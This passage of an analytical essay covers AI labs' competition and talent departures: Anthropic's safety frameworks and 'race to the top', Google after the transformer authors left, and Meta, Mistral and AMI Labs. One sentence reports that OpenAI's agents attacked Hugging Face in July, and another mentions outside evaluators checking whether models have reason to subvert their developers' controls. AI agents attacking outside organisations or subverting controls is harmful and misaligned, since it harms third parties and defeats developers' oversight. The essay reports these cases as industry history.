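OpenAI's figure is less certain. One of Reuters' October sources said OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion, whereas Axios had reported almost $70 billion a few weeks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay, even the part it passes on to cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI reports what remains after paying Microsoft. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in April that OpenAI considered Anthropic's numbers inflated, and Anthropic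 replied that it follows established accounting practice. The gap between their revenues would be smaller if both counted the same way.

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing. At the end of the first day, the market valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $901 billion, much of it on computing and roughly half of it before the end of 2030. If Anthropic had not existed, some of the capital behind this spending would surely have gone to OpenAI or Google, but probably not all of it.

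### Whether founding Anthropic was a mistake

Critics who share Anthropic's worries about AI have said for years that the company makes the problem worse. Their basic complaint, as Perrigo reports it, is that building frontier models adds to dangerous competitive pressure, however good Anthropic's safety research is. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already competing in 2021. With a third strong lab, each risks losing customers and staff to two rivals instead of one if it spends longer testing a model, and one more company has to agree to any slowdown.

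Some critics also feel misled. Early supporters had the impression that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without pushing it, by releasing only second-best models. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published such a promise, though its 2023 essay comes close, explaining that the company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. But in a pitch deck leaked that year, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. And in March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Jack Clark, its policy chief, told Perrigo that he welcomed competition.

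Anthropic's defence starts from the claim that safety research needs frontier models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Anthropic also says that some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. It adds that researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow, and that if large models prove very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic concedes that this creates a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

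I think these are good reasons to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to start a company that sells them. Jan Leike's team did influential alignment work inside OpenAI for three years. But Leike left for Anthropic in 2024, so his case does little to show that staying inside OpenAI was a lasting solution. Outside evaluation is another possible route, but in 2021 no lab gave outsiders anything close to an employee's access.

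The defence also assumes that someone will build powerful AI regardless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so how to build it matters as well as whether to. If AI would have arrived at nearly the same time without Anthropic, then having a more careful developer near the front is worth a few months' acceleration. The ChatGPT episode roughly supports the claim about timing, since OpenAI was going to release an assistant anyway. The next five years of competition could have a larger effect on when much more powerful systems arrive, and neither side has good evidence about that effect.

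So a lot depends on Anthropic's second argument, that it makes other labs more careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Unlike most claims in the dispute, this one can be checked against what the other labs did.

### Whether other labs followed Anthropic's example

The best evidence for Amodei's view is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging not to release models above certain capability levels until its safety measures were strong enough. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the other companies had all done the same within a few months.

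The order of events fits his claim, but governments were also pushing for safety frameworks. Britain asked AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before the next summit, in Seoul. Anthropic probably made the frameworks come sooner and gave them their form, but they might have appeared without it.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned in Perrigo's profile that such voluntary processes could easily give way to the profit motive. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause development when it was without adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

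This counts heavily against the "race to the top". If every lab adopted the same condition, none would have to pause during a close race, because none would have a significant lead. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since pausing alone might only give the lead to a less careful lab. But Anthropic is also one of the competitors that OpenAI and Google would risk falling behind if they paused. A critic could say that Anthropic helped create the conditions under which it then found its own promise too risky to keep.

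In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for the whole industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Altman wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*), and promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too.

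The exchange was striking because the two men had refused to join hands on a stage in India that February. It is also the quickest case of OpenAI matching an Anthropic commitment. Nine weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, checking among other things whether training has given models a reason to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

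*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies had signed with Donald Trump in late September. So a rival seems to have followed Anthropic's example again, though in a weaker form and with help from a government.

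Slowing down together is harder than sharing evaluators. Competitors that agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US waiver so that the labs can coordinate. His group's departure from OpenAI added one more lab to coordinate. In October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information predicted in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that he would soon find out how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

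Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a rule that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research on making the next generation more capable. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement that, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become.

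Delaying is a stronger signal than publishing a policy document, particularly for a company that had gone public eleven days earlier. But the delay is small, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, which will make up some of the lost time. If a rival is close behind, the effect on the frontier would be smaller still. On the day of the listing, Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. He said Anthropic was choosing about 90, which would still be about 50% faster than before.

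OpenAI had also slowed some of its work before Amodei's September essay. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that Brockman said it halted a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. This accident slowed OpenAI at least as much as anything Anthropic had asked for. Amodei no longer relies on example alone. In the November essay, he argues that only legislation can make every lab comply, and he proposes a mandatory wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve its successor.

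## Google after the authors of the transformer paper left

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017. All eight of its authors have since left Google, which spent 2023 trying to catch up with OpenAI. The departures do not seem to have caused the lag, because Google refused to release its chatbots before most of the eight left, and several of them gave its slowness with products as their reason for leaving.

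### The paper and its authors

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed a new design for neural networks that process language. The best translation systems of the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, so a computer could not work on all the words at once. The transformer relies on attention instead. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. For all the words together, the formula is:

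Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Graphics chips are very good at this arithmetic, and the larger of the paper's two models trained on eight of them for three and a half days. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

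The authors left Google over about six years. Most of the dates below come from *Transformers*, Today in the Markets' copy of a 2023 Financial Times article.

| Author | Left Google | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017, before the paper came out | Near (new) |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Cohere (new) |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive (new) |
| Noam Shazeer | Late 2021 | Character.AI (new) |
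| Ashish Vaswani | Late 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI (both new) |
| Niki Parmar | Late 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI (both new) |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI (new) |

The eight researchers came from three separate groups, worked together for some months in 2017 and then went on to other things, so Google did not lose a standing team when they left. One of them, Gomez, was an undergraduate intern. Google mostly lost individual skill, and by his co-authors' accounts Shazeer had the most of it. Uszkoreit said that getting such a network to run well on real hardware takes tricks "that only very few people have truly mastered", and Shazeer supplied most of them. Daniel De Freitas, who had started Google's main chatbot project, left when Shazeer did, so this departure, unlike the others, took leaders away from work in progress.

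Six of the transformer paper's eight authors still worked at Google in May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. The loss of these authors therefore doesn't explain how OpenAI got so far ahead in public.

### What Google built and what it released

Google's researchers went on producing language models throughout this period.

| Date | Model | Transformer authors on its paper | What the public got |
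|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT, which interprets text | None | Free download; part of Google Search from 2019 |
| October 2019 | T5, which treats every language task as turning one text into another | Shazeer | Free download |
| January 2020 | Meena, a chatbot | None | A paper |
| May 2021 | LaMDA, Meena's successor | Shazeer | Recorded conversations, then a small trial in 2022 |
| April 2022 | PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters | Shazeer | No access until 2023 |

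PaLM was more than three times the size of GPT-3 and took about eight times as much computation to train. Google published the PaLM paper about five months after Shazeer left, so the model partly reflects work from his time there, but it shows that Google could still train very large models. Google also put transformers into products, beginning with its translation service in 2018, but held back the models that could hold open-ended conversations with the public.

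De Freitas began the chatbot as a side project around 2018, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business. In 2020 the Meena team asked to release it in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

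Shazeer then joined the project, which became LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use the model, add it to Google Assistant and, later, offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow the demonstration. When the two prepared to leave, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left anyway. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

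Google had reasons for its caution. It had a search-advertising business to protect, and Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot after it gave some unhinged answers, which suggests that the risk was real.

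### Whether the departures caused the lag

Google's reluctance to release chatbots may have caused both its lag and the researchers' departures. This explanation fits the dates better than the view that Google fell behind because it lost the people who understood transformers best. Its policy was much the same before and after Shazeer and De Freitas left. Google declined to release Meena in 2020 and resisted a public LaMDA while they were still there to argue for it. In May 2022, after they had gone, it considered releasing a version of LaMDA and again decided against it, this time because an engineer, Blake Lemoine, had begun claiming that the model was sentient.

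Other authors described the same slowness. Gomez told the Financial Times that he left because Google's products weren't adopting the technology. Parmar said that Google "wanted to optimise for the existing products", and Vaswani said that it seemed easier to build a new kind of software elsewhere. All three were speaking in 2023, when they had companies to promote and ChatGPT had already made Google's caution look like a mistake. The complaints of Shazeer and De Freitas are better evidence, because colleagues heard them before the two left. Google's refusal to release chatbots can't explain every departure, though. Polosukhin left before the transformer was finished, and Uszkoreit went into biology.

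The departures could more plausibly have contributed to Google's second lag, which was in model quality. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly eight times as much computing as PaLM. Google did not announce a model that it claimed was better until December 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4's public release. This gap opened after five of the authors left in 2021, and Shazeer in particular might have narrowed it had he stayed.

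Google co-founder Sergey Brin explains the gap differently in a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025). He says Google "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously when it published the paper and by underinvesting in computing for it. He adds that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. The underinvestment began while nearly all the authors were still at Google. Around the time of the paper, Shazeer suggested to executives that Google abandon its search index and train one enormous transformer instead, and even his co-author Kaiser thought the idea was ridiculous. Keeping Shazeer would therefore not have guaranteed him the chips to train a rival to GPT-4.

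Google was late to offer the public a chatbot almost entirely because it was reluctant to release one. The departures may have delayed it by some months in matching GPT-4, but nobody has found a way to separate their effect from the effects of having too little computing power or running two competing AI labs.

### The recovery

ChatGPT changed Google's attitude within weeks. Managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, and on 6 February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the technology that Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on. Google now said it wanted to have testers try Bard even if it wasn't perfect. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a press report from 2023, cites Bloomberg's finding that Google had lowered the test scores it required of some experimental AI products, which upset some employees. As it tried to catch up,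 Google also restricted what its researchers could publish, which led more of them to leave.

In April 2023 Pichai merged Google's two AI labs, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, into Google DeepMind. Brain had produced the transformer, LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind had been training large language models of its own, so Google's researchers and chips were split between rival projects. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, took charge of the combined lab, and Jeff Dean of Brain became chief scientist. Their joint model was called Gemini, Latin for "twins". Dean explains in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that the name refers to the two labs.

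The first Gemini models came out in December 2023, and the largest, Ultra, reached the public two months later. Gemini 1.5, which could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, followed in February 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro topped the Chatbot Arena ranking in March 2025. On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which led many of the main benchmarks. About two weeks later Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and told staff to put off other projects and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. As with the alarm over ChatGPT in 2022, the code red could have sped up the model's release but not its training.

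Google thus went from being alarmed by OpenAI to alarming it in three years, but by then one of the transformer's eight authors had returned. Shazeer came back in August 2024 through a deal with Character.AI, and by early 2025 he was one of Gemini's three technical leaders, alongside Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He left again for OpenAI in June 2026. The first Gemini models and Gemini 1.5 are a better test of whether Google could do without the eight, since it built them after the last had left or was leaving. Those models brought Google roughly level with GPT-4. Google took the lead only after Shazeer's return, by which time it also had a unified lab, more computing power and Brin, one of its founders, back at work. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on Gemini.

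Computing power alone is probably not the explanation. Google had designed its own AI chips for about a decade and owned some of the world's largest data centres, yet it fell behind. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dean said that better algorithms and training data contribute as much as hardware to each new generation of models, and perhaps more. Brin said much the same at Stanford. Both have an interest in praising Google's researchers, but if their account is accurate, having the right people still made a difference.

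### What became of the authors' companies

Seven of the authors started companies, and none of those companies has become a frontier rival. Cohere, which trains general-purpose language models and sells them to businesses, came closest. Its Command R+ model, released in April 2024, scored about as well on Chatbot Arena as the original GPT-4, which was then a year old, but OpenAI and Anthropic already had better models. Cohere has since focused on what corporate customers need rather than on building the largest possible model.

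Character.AI also trained its own models, for conversations with invented or famous characters. It opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT and less than a year after its founders left Google. This weakens the claim that the technology wasn't ready, although users can tolerate more mistakes from a chatbot that plays a character than from one that answers search queries. Character.AI became popular but not a serious competitor in general-purpose AI, and it lost its founders in the 2024 deal.

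Adept built models to operate software on a user's behalf. Vaswani and Parmar left it after about a year, and Amazon hired its remaining founders in 2024. Vaswani and Parmar's next company, Essential AI, released its own small general language model in late 2025. In June 2026, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Nvidia had hired the Essential AI team, including Vaswani. In a post on Backlist's *@sharongoldman* (2026), the journalist Sharon Goldman gave difficulty raising money as one possible reason for the move.

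The other three founders worked further from frontier model development. Near first tried to teach computers to write code, then turned to blockchain payments. Inceptive uses neural networks to design molecules for medicines and vaccines. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, studies language models, but it is known for combining existing models and automating research rather than for training a giant model from scratch.

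Kaiser, who did not found a company, was the only one of the eight to go straight to a frontier lab. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list him as the lead for handling long texts. If any of the departures helped a competitor at Google's expense, his probably did, though he joined OpenAI only after it had built GPT-3.

### How the idea spread without its authors

OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer. None of the paper's eight authors worked on the model. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the transformer to his colleague Alec Radford soon after the paper appeared. Anyone else could have done the same, because Google had published the method and the code. Training the paper's larger translation model took only about 2.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, which a university could afford. A well-funded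 company could test much larger versions, and GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times as many operations to train. By March 2024, other papers had cited "Attention Is All You Need" more than 100,000 times, according to NVIDIA.

Researchers changing jobs did help OpenAI, but the most important move came earlier, when Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015. He already knew the transformer team by then. Brin named him at Stanford when explaining how OpenAI had got ahead. After Google published the transformer paper, Sutskever saw what it was good for sooner than Google's executives did.

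Keeping the paper secret might have given Google a head start. Shazeer told Patel that the idea felt "in the air" because other researchers were already working on attention, although some group still had to build it. If he was right, a competitor would have built something similar before long. Google also made little public use of language models for five years after inventing the transformer, so it might have wasted a head start of a year or two.

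## Meta after LLaMA's authors founded Mistral

By the end of June 2023, seven of the 14 researchers who wrote Meta's LLaMA paper had left the company. Four of the seven went to Mistral AI, a new competitor in Paris. Meta's next two generations of models did well without them. Llama 4 failed in 2025, but poor management and a slow response to reasoning models explain this better than the departures do.

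### LLaMA and the quarrel over computing

LLaMA came from FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the lab that Yann LeCun launched after joining Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) set out to make a model that was cheap to run. Earlier scaling research had asked how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training, and recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. The LLaMA team found that a model with 7 billion parameters was still improving after a trillion tokens. Training a small model for that long uses computing inefficiently, but it saves the owner money every time someone uses the model.

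The team trained models in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and the 65-billion-parameter model was competitive with Google's far bigger PaLM. Training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 graphics chips. The team used only publicly available data and published its mixture of sources, network design and main training settings, so a competitor could learn most of the method without hiring any of the team, as with the transformer.

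The people behind LLaMA were unhappy before it came out. McKay, in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, retells a 2023 report by The Information about two groups within FAIR that wanted the same chips. A mostly American group had released OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, in 2022. A group in Paris was working on LLaMA and felt it got too little computing power. A week before LLaMA's release, Antoine Bordes, who ran FAIR in Paris, resigned, worn out by keeping California hours. Researchers then left both groups, and Meta dropped OPT and had members of both work on Llama 2. Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, admitted to "some tension" over computing power, which leaders from different parts of the business allocated about once a month.

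The quarrel probably wasn't the only reason for the exits, because the group with more computing power lost people at about the same rate. By mid-2023, six of the 14 LLaMA authors and eight of the 19 OPT authors had left or were leaving, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by The Decoder. *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that Meta had laid some of them off and that its language-model researchers struggled to get chips and engineering help. Meta's product staff were also competing for people. In February 2023, the company set up a group to put generative AI into its apps, and several of the group's members came from FAIR.

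### Who left, and when

In May 2025, Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* traced the LLaMA paper's 14 authors through their LinkedIn profiles and found that 11 had left Meta. Those 11 and the three who stayed (Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar) match the paper's author list exactly.

| Period | Who left, and where they worked in May 2025 | LLaMA authors still at Meta |
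|---|---|---|
| Before Llama 2 (July 2023) | Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Thibaut Lavril (Mistral); Armand Joulin (Google DeepMind); Gautier Izacard (Microsoft); Edouard Grave (Kyutai) | 7 |
| Before Llama 3 (April 2024) | Eric Hambro (Anthropic) | 6 |
| Before Llama 4 (April 2025) | Baptiste Rozière (Mistral); Aurélien Rodriguez (Cohere); Naman Goyal (Thinking Machines Lab) | 3 |

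The destinations aren't always where people went first. For example, Grave left Meta in February 2023, but Kyutai, a nonprofit lab in Paris, didn't open until that November.

The seven early exits took a disproportionate share of the leadership. The LLaMA paper lists five authors as contacts, and by July 2023 only one of them, Touvron, was still at Meta. The 11 authors who left had spent more than five years at the company on average, long enough to build up team-specific knowledge. Four of them moved to Mistral within a few months of each other, which kept some of that knowledge together.

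### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta had intended LLaMA only for researchers, but someone leaked it online, and developers adopted it because it was free and very good for its size (Fortune, 2024). LeCun and Pineau then argued for releasing the next version widely. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

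Llama 2 is a poor test of how Meta managed without the researchers who left, because some of them had worked on it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 68 authors, including six of the 14 who wrote the first LLaMA paper. Two of those six, Lachaux and Lavril, had left for Mistral the month before. The list does show how fast Meta had enlarged the team, since all 14 original authors would have made up only a fifth of it.

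In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that he was bringing the company's AI groups closer together. According to Fortune (2024), the announcement was aimed largely at researchers he wanted to recruit or keep. Meta released the first Llama 3 models that April, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Meta Platforms Retakes Its Open-Source Lead*, by Huang and Palazzolo, reports that developers' reactions were mostly good. By Meta's own figures, the models generally outperformed similar-sized ones from Google, Anthropic and Mistral. The products built on them were less impressive. *Meta's newest AI model beats some peers* (O'Brien, 2024) describes Meta's AI agents confusing Facebook users by posing as people with invented life stories.

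Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, roughly 70 times as many as for the largest LLaMA. On Meta's tests, it came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which no open-weight model had done before. This is the best evidence that Meta could manage without Lample, Lacroix and the others who left in early 2023. By then they had been gone for more than a year, and their successors had solved the engineering problems of a far larger training run.

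### Why Llama 4 failed

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It advertised that Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but it had entered an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. The public version ranked about 32nd when Arena tested it. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. LeCun, who was by then leaving Meta, told the Financial Times in an interview published in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. Developers gave Llama 4 a lukewarm reception, and Meta delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, over concerns about its performance.

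The failure could be a delayed effect of the exits, since a lab's next models still draw on the work of people who have left. But if losing the Mistral group caused it, the harm did not appear in Llama 3.1, only in the model after that. The later exits fit the dates better, though they involved only three people in a large organisation. Rodriguez and Rozière left in the summer of 2024 and Goyal in February 2025, when Goyal's work on Llama 4 was presumably almost finished. Business Insider's count might still understate the loss, because it leaves out anyone who joined after the first paper, helped to build Llama 3 and then left.

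Competing models had also improved between the two releases. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released one with open weights in January 2025. In May, Business Insider noted that Meta still had no dedicated reasoning model and that developers were turning to DeepSeek and to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama 4 could disappoint people even if it was no worse than Llama 3.1, because they were comparing it with much better models.

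Keeping the Mistral group would probably not have solved this problem. Mistral released its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025, two months after Llama 4. The comparison is rough because Mistral had far less computing power than Meta, but nothing suggests that Lample and his colleagues saw the importance of reasoning models sooner than the researchers who stayed at Meta.

Google and Anthropic faced the same change and released reasoning models before Llama 4, so the change alone doesn't explain why Meta was slow. The evidence points to management. Meta chose to enter a special version on Chatbot Arena, and a shortage of skilled researchers doesn't explain that decision. Zuckerberg evidently blamed the people in charge. Newsio (2025) reports that Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, lost control of the generative-AI unit after the release. The departures and the failure may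 also share a cause, since Meta's handling of computing and priorities had helped to drive away LLaMA's authors. In that case, the departures were more an early sign of Llama 4's problems than a cause of them.

### Meta buys a new team

In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg tried to regain Meta's position in AI by hiring. As part of an investment in the data company Scale AI, he made its 28-year-old head, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* reports that Meta offered researchers at OpenAI, Apple and elsewhere signing bonuses of $100 million or more and access to vast computing resources. Some of the new hires soon left. Meta replied that some attrition was normal and that most of those leaving had been there for years.

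The new team took most of a year to release its first model, Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it Meta's most credible model yet. In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, Wonder Full led on long coding tasks but trailed both Opus 5.5 and Astra on Terminal-Bench.

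Meta therefore went from a failed model to near the top in 18 months. The exits of 2023 are thus very unlikely to have done permanent damage, at least to a company that can spend tens of billions of dollars on AI. The recovery doesn't show that researchers can be replaced cheaply, or how much of it was due to the new staff rather than the new managers or Prometheus, the enormous data centre where Meta trained the Wonder models. Meta also recovered partly by hiring people away from OpenAI and other labs.

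### What Mistral added

Lample and Lacroix founded Mistral in the spring of 2023 with Arthur Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind and became chief executive. Investors put in €105 million that June, before the company had a product.

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. It had about 7 billion parameters, and in Mistral's tests it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark the company reported. In December Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains eight sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects two of them to process each token. Mixtral therefore uses only about 13 billion of its roughly 47 billion parameters for any one token, so it runs much faster than an ordinary model of its size. Mistral reported that Mixtral matched or beat the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on most benchmarks.

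These were excellent results for a company less than a year old, and they show that the researchers who left Meta took valuable skill with them. They may also show the benefit of trying an idea that Meta had passed over. Google researchers, including Noam Shazeer, published the modern form of the mixture of experts in 2017, so Meta knew about it. But Meta chose an ordinary design for Llama 3.1, saying it wanted stable training, and first used a mixture of experts in a Llama model with Llama 4, 16 months after Mixtral. If Lample's group had stayed at Meta, developers might have waited longer for a good open-weight model of this kind.

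They wouldn't have waited long, though. Alibaba and DeepSeek each released an open-weight model in late November 2023 that, by their own tests, beat the largest Llama 2. Mixtral's main advantage over these models was that it was cheaper to run, and Llama 3 overtook it four months later. There is also little sign that Mistral changed Meta's plans, since Meta had committed to open weights with Llama 2 before Mistral released anything. Mistral probably brought efficient open-weight models forward by a few months in 2023 and 2024, but it's hard to find any effect after that.

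Mistral's effect on the frontier is even harder to find. The company came closest to the frontier in February 2024, when it released Mistral Large and claimed that it ranked second to GPT-4 among models publicly available through an API. Anthropic released Claude 3 a week later. OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot, but there is no comparable account of a leading lab changing its schedule because of Mistral.

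Mistral has since grown steadily without closing the gap. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). It sells to companies such as Airbus and BMW and presents itself as a European alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. That appeal grew in the summer of 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Customers worried about losing access may choose Mistral even if better models exist, so Mistral can do well without putting much pressure on the leaders.

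In October 2026, Mistral launched a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 50 billion at a time. It scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full 56, so Mistral is now far behind Meta, the lab Lample and Lacroix left. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, but that at least five Chinese open-weight models did better. Its one outstanding result was 81.7% on a cybersecurity test, which Mistral calls the highest score of any model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero, but both declined some of the tasks, so their scores don't measure what they could do.

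ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* reports that Mensch told the Financial Times the new money would give Mistral about as much computing power as the Chinese labs have. A shortage of computing power probably explains part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the Chinese models that beat Large 4, has only about a third as many parameters. The skill of the LLaMA authors at Mistral hasn't been enough to keep the company at the front.

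### LeCun and AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said the work had begun as a project inside FAIR, with support from Zuckerberg. Meta then focused on catching up with its competitors, which left less room for the project, and LeCun realised he could raise enough money to continue it elsewhere. Several of the transformer's authors gave similar reasons for leaving Google, but they wanted to get products out sooner, while LeCun wanted to do longer-term research.

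He also disagrees with nearly everyone at the frontier labs about how to reach human-level AI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end. He had been slightly milder in June, when he said improving them could be one path but "kind of a slow way". AMI Labs is instead building world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions. A system with a good world model could predict where several possible actions would lead and choose the best.

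It builds on a design called JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. A model that generates video has to predict every detail of the next frame, even details nobody could foresee, such as the movement of individual leaves. A JEPA first turns a scene into a list of numbers that summarizes its important features, then predicts only the summary of what is missing or comes next. LeCun hopes this lets a system learn how the physical world behaves without having to predict unforeseeable details.

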